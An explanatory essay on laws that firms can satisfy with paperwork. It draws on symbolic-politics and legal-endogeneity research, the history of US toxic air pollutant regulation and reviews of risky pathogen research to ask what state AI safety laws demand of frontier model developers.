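# Minimal-compliance lawmaking and what AI safety laws demand of developers

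## Why legislatures pass, and firms prefer, rules that are cheap to satisfy

Minimal-compliance lawmaking is the passing of rules that firms can satisfy with little change to their conduct, whether or not the drafters intended it. It is an old problem in safety regulation, where an accident or a scare creates demand for a law and the legislature has to write one before anyone knows quite what would reduce the danger. Suppose a statute requires every chemical plant to file a plan for handling leaks. A plant owner can obey the law in full by filing the plan on time, while keeping his old valves and leaving his neighbours at the same risk of chlorine exposure as before.

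The same question also arises for artificial intelligence. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, answer questions about chemistry and carry out long tasks on a computer. The laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They depend heavily on the safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. Catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Like the owner of the chemical plant, the developer both writes the policy and carries it out. Scholars of politics and organisations had studied this arrangement for decades before frontier models existed.

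### Why lawmakers settle for reassurance

Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, coined the term satisficing (from "satisfy" and "suffice") for taking the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), described two ways of doing this. A decision maker can find the best answer to a simplified version of the problem, or a tolerable answer to the realistic version. Simon had in mind people who lack the information or time to find the best answer to the real problem.

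Legislators usually have only a few months to respond to a worried public, and they negotiate with an industry that knows far more about the technology than they do. They treat a bill as good enough if it can pass and constituents will accept it as a response. Such a bill may not reduce the danger. Nobody can test that before the vote, and few people do afterwards.

Simon's idea explains why the search stops early, but not what satisfies the public. The usual starting point for that question is the political scientist Murray Edelman, who asked in *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960) why groups go quiet about a policy. He distinguished between two things they might want from it, resources (meaning goods or the freedom to act) and a symbol suggesting that somebody has dealt with a threat to them. A group may go quiet even if a statute supplies the symbol and very little of the resources.

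Murray Edelman's *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) contrasts small, organised groups that have precise information and want specific benefits with a large, unorganised public whose information is inexact. The economist Arnold Kling set out its main passages in Econlib's *A Must Read* (2010). Edelman argues that antitrust law, utility regulation and banking controls are useful to most voters largely as symbols, and that they indirectly let the organised groups claim more than they could with no law at all. On this account, a weak law can leave the public worse off, because people stop watching once they believe the problem is being dealt with. Edelman also observes that the provisions that matter least for who gets what tend to receive the most publicity.

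Murray Edelman's *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs* (1973) illustrates the mechanism with a gas company. If the company raised its prices every year or two on its own authority, customers would protest and call for public ownership, but few complain when a state commission approves the same increases. They cannot easily tell which price ceilings protect them and which exploit them, they are anxious about being overcharged, and they want to believe the commission is doing its job. Edelman thought this combination of ambiguity and widespread anxiety makes a policy symbolic. A traffic light does not have this effect, because people who want one on their corner know whether they have got it. He considered the pollution laws of the time ambiguous, since their passage gave worried people a sense of victory while it remained unclear whether the laws came with the money or the will to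 enforce them.

Rules that are easy to satisfy need not come from bad faith. Murray Edelman thought the most powerful political symbols come from people, including officials, who believe in them. The legal scholar John Dwyer later used the term "symbolic legislation" for statutes that respond to public concern by declaring a goal but lack a workable way to reach it. His example was legislation on toxic air pollution.

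Rare disasters fit the condition of ambiguity very well. Neighbours could live beside a plant for a lifetime and never learn whether its chance of exploding each year was one in a thousand or one in ten thousand.

Murray Edelman's argument is best supported for price regulation, where he could cite decades of studies by economists. The evidence is thinner for pollution, where he mostly asserted his claim. The argument is also hard to refute. In 2010 Kling applied it to Elizabeth Warren and the new federal agency for consumer finance, predicting that banks would extract money more efficiently with her in place. A reader objected that the financial industry was fighting Warren, which would be odd if she were an empty symbol. Another reader wondered whether the industry was only pretending to fight. If that reply is allowed, lobbying against a law can never count as evidence that the law would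 constrain firms. Their behavior after a law passes is better evidence than their statements beforehand.

### How a firm's paperwork becomes the test of compliance

Firms also satisfice. A company that faces a new statute asks its lawyers and managers what will be enough to comply, and if the statute is vague, their answer can become the law. The sociologist Lauren Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, because the law's meaning comes partly from within the organisations it regulates. She developed the idea for American employment discrimination law, beginning with the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

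Lauren Edelman (2016) points out in *Working Law* that antidiscrimination statutes are broad. They forbid discrimination but leave open much of what an employer must do to avoid it, and none explicitly requires a particular office or procedure. Personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap by setting up equal opportunity offices, grievance procedures, written antidiscrimination policies and formal systems of discipline, and employment lawyers reassured their clients that these structures would protect them from liability. Other employers copied the structures, which became standard at respectable companies within a few decades.

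But some employers gave the new offices no authority to change how managers behaved, and some managers used formal evaluations to cover up discrimination. Managers also changed the aim of antidiscrimination policy by recasting it as diversity management and counting diversity of dress style alongside race. These are all examples of symbolic compliance, which means adopting policies, offices or documents that signal obedience to a law without changing the conduct it was aimed at. The opposite, substantive compliance, means changing that conduct as lawmakers intended.

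In the last step, employers' lawyers argue in court that a company with a grievance procedure treats people fairly. Most federal judges have held leadership posts in organisations and represented large ones as clients, and the argument sounds reasonable to them. They begin to treat the existence of the procedure as evidence that no discrimination took place, and the employers' own idea of compliance becomes the legal one.

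Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested this in *When organizations rule*, using a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Details of the method, and further results from the same data, come from *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015). The researchers searched a legal database and found 34,578 opinions from district courts, where federal trials take place, and 16,604 from circuit courts, which hear appeals. They put the opinions in date order and took every fiftieth, moving to the next if one did not decide the merits of a claim. Law students with at least 100 hours of training for the task then recorded whether the judge mentioned each of 45 kinds of organisational structure, whether the judge thought it relevant to whether discrimination had occurred, and whether the judge deferred to it, which meant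 inferring that there was no discrimination without examining whether the structure worked.

Some judges who deferred never asked whether a procedure was adequate. Others called it adequate while reciting facts that showed the opposite, and some openly conceded the defect. In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), an employee said that her supervisor had harassed her. Under her employer's policy, she had to report harassment first to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and the policy included no promise of protection against retaliation. The court acknowledged the problem but ruled for the employer, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do."

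Other judges examined employers' rules more closely. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), the employer defended its refusal to promote a woman by citing its rule against nepotism, since her husband worked there too. The court ruled in her favor, finding that her promotion would not have broken the rule, that the company had often not applied it to men whose wives were employees, and that nobody had mentioned it to her until she complained.

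Deference grew more common over the period. Judges deferred in between a fifth and just under a third of district court opinions during the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35 percent by 1999. In circuit court opinions, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30 percent by the mid-1990s. Employers also won more often when judges deferred. In the regression by Krieger and colleagues, each structure that a judge deferred to cut the employee's odds of even a partial victory by about two thirds, while each structure that a judge examined and found adequate cut them by about 70 percent. An unexamined policy therefore helped the employer nearly as much as one that had survived scrutiny. Judges deferred to almost twice as many structures as they examined and approved.

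The researchers could not observe the judges' reasoning, and a judge who had already decided for the employer might have cited the grievance procedure only to justify the ruling. They offer two reasons to doubt that this fully explains the association. It stayed as strong when they controlled for how conservative the judge was, and was strongest among liberal judges. It also held in cases that employers were asking the court to end before trial, where the rules forbid a judge to draw inferences against the employee. Those checks help, but they don't settle the direction of causation. Krieger and colleagues reply that the direction hardly matters for their theory, because employers who read the opinions learn the same lesson either way. That seems right about employers' incentives. The coders also had only the written opinions, so they would count a judge who studied a policy closely but wrote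 nothing about it as having deferred.

The study also measures what courts accepted, and a court can uncritically accept a policy that happens to work. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) raises a similar objection to *Working Law*. It grants much of the theory but holds that managers' versions of the law are not always bad for equality at work, even if market pressures and legal habits often make them so. Research that Lauren Edelman's own group cites offers evidence for this. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly found in 2006 that holding organisations to account for tangible goals, such as hiring and promotion targets and timetables agreed with a federal agency, raised the numbers of women and minorities in management. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes did little. A new office or document therefore does not by itself show that a firm is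 pretending. Much depends on whether it commits the firm to a result that an outsider can check.

### The firm's choice as an inequality

One can put the firm's side of the matter in a line. Symbolic compliance is the cheaper course when

*cost of symbolic compliance + (chance of being faulted × penalty) < cost of substantive compliance.*

In an invented example, a policy, an officer to look after it and an annual report cost a firm $1 million, while making the product safer would cost $20 million, mostly from delay. If the firm does only the paperwork, there is a 5 percent chance that a regulator or court finds fault and imposes a $10 million penalty. The expected penalty is therefore $500,000, which brings the expected cost of doing only the paperwork to $1.5 million, compared with $20 million for changing the product. The table varies these assumptions.

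| Change from the first case | Symbolic cost | Chance of fault | Penalty | Symbolic total | Substantive cost | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1m | 5% | $10m | $1.5m | $20m | Symbolic |
| Detection is certain | $1m | 100% | $10m | $11m | $20m | Symbolic |
| Penalty is ten times larger | $1m | 5% | $100m | $6m | $20m | Symbolic |
| Larger penalty, better detection | $1m | 25% | $100m | $26m | $20m | Substantive |
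| Paperwork is hard to produce | $18m | 5% | $10m | $18.5m | $20m | Symbolic, barely |
| Safety becomes cheap | $1m | 5% | $10m | $1.5m | $1.2m | Substantive |

People tend to overlook the second row. With a penalty of $10 million, extra inspectors would not deter the firm, because it does better to break the spirit of the law even if it is sure to be caught. Raising the penalty alone is not much better, since at a 5 percent chance of detection it would have to exceed $380 million before the firm changed course. Deterrence depends on the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection, so a legislature that raises one and neglects the other achieves little.

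For the paperwork row, by contrast, suppose the law requires a report with test results that an outsider could reproduce. The firm can't write that report without running the tests, which means paying for most of the substantive work. This narrows the gap between the two courses to $1.5 million, which a modest penalty will close.

Legal endogeneity describes how paperwork gets cheaper over time as consultants sell the same templates to everyone, and how firms become less likely to be faulted as judges come to accept those templates as proof of compliance.

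Three features can make a statute easy to satisfy from the start. A vague standard, such as a duty to take "reasonable" care with no measure attached, makes it hard to show that a firm fell short. Self-assessment lets the firm decide whether a rule applies to it or whether it has met the rule. A documentation duty requires the firm to produce a plan, policy or report, which it can often do without changing the activity the document describes.

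The inequality is a simplification. It includes only the law's effects on a firm, so it understates the incentive to invest in safety. An explosion also destroys the plant, brings lawsuits and drives away customers, and a firm that expects to bear those losses will find that some safety measures pay for themselves. Few firms have these numbers, however. A satisficing firm stops adding precautions once its lawyers call its position defensible, which may mean far more or far less precaution than the cheapest option. The inequality is therefore a fair guide to which way a change in the law will push firms, but it doesn't reliably predict how much any one of them will spend.

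### What a law adds

In the cases so far, the firm avoids something the law was meant to bring about. A firm can also obey in full, without evading anything, and leave the danger unchanged, because the law may require only what the firm was already doing. A law adds the difference between what it requires and what the firm would have done anyway.

Say that a developer tests each new AI model for six weeks before release. A law that requires four weeks adds nothing for that developer, however strictly the state enforces it. A law that requires ten adds four. For a competitor that tests for one week, even the four-week rule adds three, so the same statute can be empty for the leading firm and demanding for the laggard. And the amount can change. If a race for customers would later have cut the first developer's testing to two weeks, the four-week rule that looked idle adds two. (Four extra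 weeks of testing are still not the same as four weeks' worth of safety. That depends on what the tests can find.)

A law's effect on a firm is hard to measure because nobody observes what the firm would have done without it. The obvious method, comparing conduct before and after the law, can mislead in either direction. Firms sometimes improve their practices while a bill is pending, either to prepare for it or to persuade legislators that the law is unnecessary, and the comparison then understates the law's effect. If practices were already improving for other reasons, the comparison overstates it.

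Safety frameworks raise this difficulty because several AI developers had published one before any state required it. For those companies, a duty to publish a framework adds little at first. A duty to follow the published framework could add much more, because a developer can rewrite a voluntary promise as soon as it becomes burdensome.

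## Toxic air pollutants in the United States, 1970 to 1990

A law can also add little because it is too strict. When Congress rewrote the Clean Air Act in 1970, it added section 112 on hazardous air pollutants, which are substances such as asbestos and benzene that can kill people or make them irreversibly ill. The section was very strict on paper, but by 1990 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had set standards for only seven of these substances. A factory that released some other carcinogen could therefore comply with section 112 without doing anything.

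### How a strict duty led to delay

Under Section 112, EPA first listed a pollutant based on evidence that it was hazardous. It then had 180 days to propose emission limits for the plants that released the pollutant, and another 180 to finalize them. The limits had to provide "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health", and the text did not mention cost. Existing plants had 90 days to comply, but EPA could give them up to two years if they needed time to install equipment. Citizens could sue if EPA missed a deadline after listing. To remove a substance from the list, EPA had to show that it was "clearly" not hazardous, which is nearly impossible.

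A standard based only on health was unworkable for carcinogens. EPA assumed that the risk from a carcinogen falls with exposure and reaches zero only at zero exposure. An agency that could consider only health therefore had no reason to set a limit above zero. But zero emissions would have put many major American industries out of business, as Garrett and Winner (1992) point out in *Regulation of Hazardous Emissions*.

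Congress does not seem to have expected the problem to grow so large. The policy scholar John Graham traced the history in *The Failure of Agency-Forcing* (1985). The Senate committee had a "limited number of pollutants" in mind and named four candidates. Its bill would have banned emissions of a listed substance unless EPA could show that a less strict control would prevent harm. Negotiators from the two chambers dropped the ban but did not say that EPA could weigh costs. By 1977 EPA had 37 priority candidates, many of them known to cause cancer in animals or workers. Estimates of the cancers associated with them ranged from several hundred to several thousand a year.

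Section 112 set no deadline for listing a pollutant, which was the first step, so EPA delayed listing. It put off listing vinyl chloride, a raw material for plastics, from May 1974 until December 1975, when it was ready to propose emission limits on the same day. For later candidates, it developed an elaborate scientific review. Staff took one to two years to write a health assessment, and a board of outside scientists took another three to six months to approve it. By June 1983, EPA had begun assessments for 19 of the 37 pollutants, and the board had approved two. Benzene made EPA even more cautious. The agency listed it in 1977, issued the first final limits in 1984 and faced lawsuits over the delay. Some staff felt that the agency "got burned on benzene", and EPA began to publish notices of "intent to regulate" instead of formal listings.

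EPA softened the standards it did write. It considered banning asbestos emissions but decided against it, partly because of the economic consequences. For vinyl chloride, it required the best available technology, and the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, sued, arguing that this was too lenient. In the settlement, EPA apparently agreed to tighten the standard and adopt zero emissions as a goal, but it never did so.

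A federal appeals court finally took up the zero-emissions question in 1987, in another case about vinyl chloride. It ruled that EPA must first decide what level of risk is acceptable based on health alone, and that "safe" need not mean free of risk. EPA could then consider cost and feasibility when it chose how much safety margin to add. According to *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act* (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992), the court did not define an acceptable risk, which left EPA with much the same policy choice as before. By 1990 EPA had listed eight pollutants and regulated certain sources of seven.

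Graham counts five EPA administrators, of different parties and varying commitment to the environment, and finds that none of them made section 112 work. That makes it hard to blame the people in charge instead of the statute. Under Anne Gorsuch, President Reagan's first EPA administrator, the agency issued no listings, proposals or final rules under the section in two years, but the Carter administration had done little better, with three listings and no final standards. Garrett and Winner add that many observers thought toxic emissions mainly harmed workers, whom a different agency protected. That view changed in 1989, when the first national inventory of toxic releases showed how much was going into the air. The earlier view helps to explain why the programme had a low priority, but not why EPA held back from listing substances that it already accepted were carcinogens.

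### Two views of an impossible mandate

In *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation* (1990), John Dwyer called section 112 "more symbolic than functional". A legislator who votes for an ample margin of safety gets credit for protecting health without having to say how many jobs he would give up to prevent one case of cancer. That decision is left to EPA and the courts. Since EPA can't carry out the law as written, it stalls or quietly considers cost anyway, and the real bargaining moves out of public view. The agency then takes the blame for failing. Dwyer thought legislators had knowingly backed provisions that were unlikely to be carried out.

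The political setting in 1970 partly supports Dwyer. Edmund Muskie, the chief author of the Senate bill, was likely to run for president and wanted to refute consumer advocate Ralph Nader's charge that he was soft on polluters. But Graham also notes that the dispute over hazardous pollutants got almost no publicity, because attention was on car exhaust. Legislators could hardly have won many votes with a provision that few voters had heard of. Dwyer's account of legislators taking credit therefore fits the Clean Air Act as a whole better than it fits section 112. His account of what happened at EPA afterwards, however, matches the record closely.

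The lawyer Christopher Giovinazzo took the opposite view of such laws in *Defending Overstatement* (2006). He agrees that parts of the Clean Air Act demand the impossible, but argues that Congress overstated its demands on purpose. Congress expected industry to plead cost and scientific uncertainty at every stage, so it ruled those excuses out in advance. Although nobody enforces the words literally, they still push a reluctant agency further than a balanced statute would, because a balanced one gives lobbyists something to argue about each time.

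Giovinazzo's main evidence comes from section 109 of the Clean Air Act, which requires EPA to limit the concentration of common pollutants, such as ozone and soot, in the air based only on health. In 1977 a House committee admitted that safe thresholds for these pollutants probably did not exist, but it kept the idea as "a necessary myth to permit the setting of some standards." In 2001 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the ban on considering cost. Giovinazzo reports that emissions of the six pollutants with such limits fell 48 percent after 1970 while the economy grew 164 percent.

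This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the same Act imposed controls on cars and new factories, which could have produced much of the fall without any overstatement. Also, 146 million Americans still lived in areas that failed at least one of the limits in 2002.

The more important difficulty is that sections 109 and 112 put the impossible demand in different places. Under section 109, EPA sets a target for the air without regard to cost. EPA and the states then decide which sources should cut their emissions and by how much, and they may consider cost in doing so. Giovinazzo says that overstatement works because it forces the agency to begin while leaving it discretion over the details. Under section 112, by contrast, EPA could choose whether to begin, but once it had begun it appeared to have almost no discretion. His defence may well be right about section 109, but it also gives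 a good explanation of why section 112 failed.

The Environmental Defense Fund's lawsuit can be counted as one success under section 112. EPA finished its first three standards, for asbestos, beryllium and mercury, only after the group obtained a court order. That order enforced a deadline, so the group could have brought the same suit under a statute with the same deadline and an achievable standard.

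### The 1990 repair

By the mid-1980s environmental groups were willing to accept less strict standards, based on the best available technology, if EPA would list far more substances, according to *The Trial of Hazardous Air Pollution Regulation*, which appeared 16 years after section 112 became law. The 1990 amendments roughly followed this approach. Congress wrote a list of 189 pollutants into the statute, so EPA could no longer avoid regulating a pollutant by declining to list it. EPA had to identify the kinds of plant that released these pollutants and set standards for each kind. The strictest standards apply to major sources, which can emit at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of several together.

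For these plants, EPA must require the greatest reduction it considers achievable, taking cost into account. But the statute sets a minimum, known as the floor, based on what the cleanest plants already achieve. The limit for existing plants must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12 percent of plants of that kind. If there are fewer than 30 such plants, EPA averages the best five. A new plant must match the best-controlled similar plant.

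Take an invented industry with 50 plants, where EPA measures grams of a pollutant released per kilogram of product. Twelve percent of 50 is six. Suppose the six cleanest plants release 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 grams. The floor is then

*(0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.7) ÷ 6 = 0.4 grams.*

A plant that releases 2 grams has to cut its emissions by 80 percent. Two of the six cleanest plants also have to improve, because they emit more than the group's average. A new plant may emit no more than 0.2 grams. If the industry had only 20 plants, with the same ones cleanest, EPA would average the first five figures and get 0.34 grams. In each case, EPA may set a limit stricter than the floor if it judges the extra cost reasonable, but it may not set a looser one.

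With this method EPA could act without first finding a safe dose, and companies could not easily call a limit impossible when some of their competitors were already meeting it. The weakness is that the floor is only as good as the leaders. If the six cleanest plants had all released 1.9 grams and everyone else 2, the floor would have required a cut of 5 percent, however dangerous the pollutant was. (A regulator might set a similar benchmark for AI developers, though emissions are much easier to measure than the safety of a model.)

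Congress also required EPA to issue standards for 40 categories of plant within two years, a quarter of all listed categories within four, half within seven and the rest within ten. If EPA was more than 18 months late on a category, the major plants in that category had to apply for individual permits, and the permitting authority, usually a state, would set limits equivalent to the missing standard. EPA delays therefore no longer guaranteed that a company would escape regulation.

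The health standard returned as a second step. Within eight years of setting a technology standard for major sources, EPA must check the risk that remains. If the most exposed person still faces a lifetime cancer risk above one in a million, EPA must issue a further standard that gives an ample margin of safety. Mank (1994) objected in *What Comes after Technology* that this was essentially the approach that had already failed. Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026) describes the rule of thumb EPA uses, which comes from its 1989 benzene standard. The agency must eliminate risks above one in 10,000 and may ignore those below one in a million. Between the two, it has discretion and can consider cost. EPA reviews the remaining risk once for each standard, but it must check every eight years whether better control technology has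 appeared.

### What the repair achieved

In 1992 Wichers and colleagues suspected that the new programme might be no more effective than the old one. They were wrong about how much EPA would regulate. EPA has since issued standards for well over 100 categories of plant, or more than 230 by the higher of two Congressional Research Service counts.

Graham had also argued against writing a list into the statute, because scientific priorities change and Congress is poorly equipped to keep up with them. His argument had a precedent in 1977, when Congress gave EPA one or two years to decide whether four named pollutants were hazardous, and EPA failed to list and regulate any of them on time. But the 1977 order left the apparent demand for zero emissions in place, while the 1990 amendments put an achievable standard ahead of it. A list seems to have been useful only once EPA could act on it without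 first having to demand zero emissions.

The work was still slow. Hardenbergh (2002) found in *Air Toxics* that EPA had made progress but was having trouble meeting its deadlines, the last of which had passed in 2000. Also in 2002, the environmental law group Earthjustice accused the agency in *EPA Violates Clean Air Act* of adopting rules that would prolong the public's exposure.

The effect on emissions is harder to isolate. EPA estimates that American emissions of toxic air pollutants fell by about three quarters between 1990 and 2017. That total includes emissions from cars and trucks, which other parts of the Act regulate, and some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. For example, benzene emissions from some plants dropped substantially between the listing in 1977 and the first standards in 1984, and Graham attributes most of that drop to economic conditions. Still, the floor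 required large cuts from plants that were much dirtier than the cleanest in their industry, and the old section 112 had not required such cuts for any pollutant that EPA left off its list.

Some of these gains are now less secure. In 2024 EPA issued a rule for plants that emit any of seven especially persistent pollutants, such as mercury. It kept plants already under the strict standard subject to it even if their emissions fell below the threshold for a major source. Congress repealed the rule in 2025. Supporters of the repeal said the prospect of lighter regulation would give plants a reason to cut emissions. Opponents feared that emissions would rise again. A plant that had cut its emissions from 12 tons a year to 2 under the strict standard could in principle reclassify itself and go back up to 9, unless another rule stopped it. In 2026 EPA also repealed tighter limits it had set two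 years earlier for coal-fired power plants, and the Senate voted against taking up a resolution to block the repeal.

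## Reviews of risky pathogen research: a vague test of what is covered

Under the old section 112, a pollutant went unregulated if EPA never listed it. American reviews of risky pathogen research had a similar gap. A project got the extra review only if the agency planning to fund it judged that it qualified, and between 2017 and 2025 agencies sent just four projects for that review.

Gain-of-function research changes an organism's genes in ways that give it a new trait or strengthen an existing one. The reviews covered a small part of this field, experiments that could make a pathogen more transmissible (it spreads more easily) or more virulent (it causes worse disease). As with catastrophic risk from AI, a disaster would be rare but could kill millions of people, and most of those who can judge what an experiment might produce work in the field themselves.

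### From the flu experiments to the 2017 framework

By 2011 two research teams with American government funding had altered avian flu viruses so that they could pass between mammals. Before the teams published, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the government, urged them to leave out key details. The board changed its mind in March 2012, after the teams revised their papers, and both papers appeared that year.

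Two unrelated lapses in 2014 added to the worry about laboratory safety. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory, believing they had killed the bacteria, and researchers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a cold room. That autumn the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza viruses or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more transmissible or more harmful. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of biomedical research, identified 21 affected projects, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

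In 2016 NSABB recommended an additional review for any experiment that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent. It also asked the government to find a way to cover such work whoever paid for it. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) took up the first recommendation in a 2017 framework. But the framework was a condition of HHS funding, not a statute, so it did not apply to a company spending its own money. A separate programme regulates private laboratories, but only if they hold pathogens or toxins on a federal list. White House officials could not tell GAO how much research on enhanced pathogens was privately funded.

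### How a project reached review

A proposal first went through ordinary scientific review. A funding agency that wanted to support it then had to decide whether the work was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This was a pathogen that had been made more transmissible or virulent and was likely to be highly transmissible, capable of uncontrollable spread and highly virulent. The framework excluded viruses found in nature, as well as disease surveillance and vaccine development.

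A group of experts from across the department reviewed a proposal only if the agency answered yes. The group weighed the risks and benefits and gave advice, which the agency did not have to follow. Unlike employers deciding whether New York City's law on hiring algorithms covers them, the agency was not judging its own conduct. Still, it had already found the project worth funding, and a referral would delay it.

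GAO describes a grant that shows how the definition could keep research out of review. The EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation, proposed to study the risk that SARS-like coronaviruses in bats would spread to people. NIH officials decided that the framework did not apply, because nobody had shown that these viruses infected humans and because they did not expect the experiments to make them more dangerous to humans. A later progress report described new hybrid viruses. NIH saw a risk and added a condition that work on them must stop if they grew more than a set amount. It was therefore using ordinary grant oversight to manage a risk that the framework's reviewers had never considered. In *Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy*, Gillum (2025) criticises oversight that concentrates on proposals, because the risk can change once the research is under way.

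The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of HHS that coordinated the reviews, keeps the official list of cases on its *Research Reviews* page. NIH referred two flu projects in 2018, one in 2019 and one in 2024. The two from 2018 had passed scientific review in 2013 and then lost funding for some experiments in the 2014 pause, so the framework produced only two referrals of new proposals in seven years.

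Review does seem to have mattered for the projects that reached it, so the doubt is about projects that were never reviewed. The experts approved the two older projects with changes, which NIH wrote into the terms of the awards. NIH did not fund the enhanced-pathogen work in either of the newer ones. Official accounts of the 2019 project differ. GAO reported in 2023 that the experts had found it acceptable with further precautions, while ASPR now describes the enhanced-pathogen part as unacceptable as proposed.

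### Two complaints about the wording

GAO complained in 2023 that HHS had never explained how likely an outcome had to be before an agency should "reasonably" anticipate it. One expert told the auditors that some people might read the phrase as more likely than not, and others as certain. The framework cited an earlier NSABB report for examples, but the examples only repeated the definition. HHS and CDC officials conceded that the test was subjective. NIH officials called it well defined and adequate, although NIH's own infectious-disease institute, which made all the referrals, had written extra guidance for staff to err on the side of inclusion.

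According to the minutes of its January 2023 meeting, the federal advisory board found the definition of a dangerous pathogen "too narrow" because a pathogen had to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent (NSABB, 2023). A virus that spread as easily as measles but killed one patient in a thousand might not have qualified, even though it could kill many people. The board proposed covering pathogens that were at least moderately transmissible or moderately virulent if they also posed a severe threat to public health or national security. It also wanted to end the blanket exclusions for surveillance and vaccine work, and it repeated its 2016 advice to cover research regardless of funding.

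But the board kept the words "reasonably anticipated" and added another vague word, "moderately". Its proposal would have required review of more research without specifying how probable a bad outcome had to be.

### The researchers' reply

Many virologists thought the existing rules worked. At the same meeting, Kari Debbink of Johns Hopkins University said that researchers took the risks seriously and already worked under several layers of rules. Jeremy Kamil of Louisiana State University argued that the largest new viral threats come from nature, and that delays could hold up antiviral drugs and the tracking of new variants. On this view, agencies referred few projects because scientists proposed few that qualified. CDC officials told GAO that they did not typically fund such work and had received no requests for it by September 2022.

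The other worry was how much research a broader test would cover. In a New York Times article by Zimmer and Mueller (2023), the virologist Angela Rasmussen asked, "Who decides what's reasonable, and who decides what's anticipated?" She wondered whether the change would affect a few more studies or nearly all of virology. In the same article, Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, welcomed the board's approach. He thought the government should judge research by the pathogen that might result, whatever the method.

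There was already evidence that broad coverage could interfere with public health. During the COVID-19 pandemic, CDC kept the virus itself off the list of specially regulated pathogens. Listing it would have required laboratories to report every positive patient sample and would have limited much of the work on treatments to registered laboratories with vetted staff. CDC could waive such rules in an emergency, but for no more than 60 days. In 2021 it listed only certain hybrids of the COVID and SARS viruses. The listing therefore did not cover the virus that Boston University researchers made in 2022 by combining two strains of the COVID virus.

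### Why four referrals fit either reading

Critics drew the opposite conclusion from the same small number. In *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, the campaign group U.S. Right to Know said NIH's internal process was missing risky projects. According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), when NIH's infectious-disease institute decided that a proposal needed the department's review, the applicants could go ahead with the review, change or remove the risky part, or submit a new proposal. A third possibility is that some applicants gave up dangerous experiments and so never appeared in the count.

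The invented figures below show how each account could produce four referrals.

| Account | Proposals that met the definition | Spotted by the agency | Changed or withdrawn before referral | Referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little risky work | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Agency missed most of it | 40 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Applicants avoided review | 40 | 40 | 36 | 4 |

The first account suggests that the framework had little to do, the second that it failed, and the third that it worked mainly as a deterrent. The public record contains only the last column.

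There is also no good figure to compare the referrals with. NIH told GAO that it supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving 15 especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. That figure is a poor comparison for the four referrals because it includes all work with those agents, whether or not anyone was making them more dangerous, and counts long projects again each year. It also leaves out work on other pathogens that the framework could have covered. The 21 projects in the 2014 pause are a closer comparison. Only two of them later went to review, but the others may have ended, changed or fallen outside the framework's narrower definition.

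The officials' assurances don't settle the matter either, because an agency that reads "reasonably anticipated" as "nearly certain" will sincerely report that it receives hardly any qualifying proposals. Counting disasters can't test the framework, because disasters are too rare. GAO also notes that some laboratory changes to a pathogen may look the same as natural ones, which can make it hard to tell where an outbreak began.

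Better evidence would come from independent scientists rereading a sample of proposals that agencies had not referred. HHS could also publish the numbers of proposals that applicants had changed and that agencies had rejected because of the risk. In 2026 GAO recommended that HHS publish more about the results of its risk reviews, and HHS neither agreed nor disagreed. By December 2025 HHS had not carried out GAO's 2023 recommendation to define "reasonably anticipated".

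### A broader ban, with another uncertain boundary

The White House had meanwhile tried to replace the framework. In May 2024 its Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a single policy for several kinds of risky biological research, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains that on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order requiring the office to revise or replace that policy within 120 days. The order also called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research", and in June NIH suspended projects. The replacement was almost eleven months late. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason to miss the deadline.

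The suspensions were the researchers' best evidence that broad definitions cover ordinary work. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, the suspensions stopped 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the halted work concerned antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen. But agencies were carrying out an emergency order, and a more careful broad definition might have covered less.

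In July, the United States Government (2026) released a policy that bans federal funding for research that carries a "substantial risk" of any of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility, and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". Agencies may fund research that "could potentially" lead to such an outcome only after a new independent body has reviewed it and made a recommendation. The policy partly addresses GAO's complaint by defining "has the potential" to mean that relevant experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", not merely think it technically possible. But it does not define the point at which a non-trivial likelihood becomes a substantial risk, which separates research that needs review from research the government will not fund.

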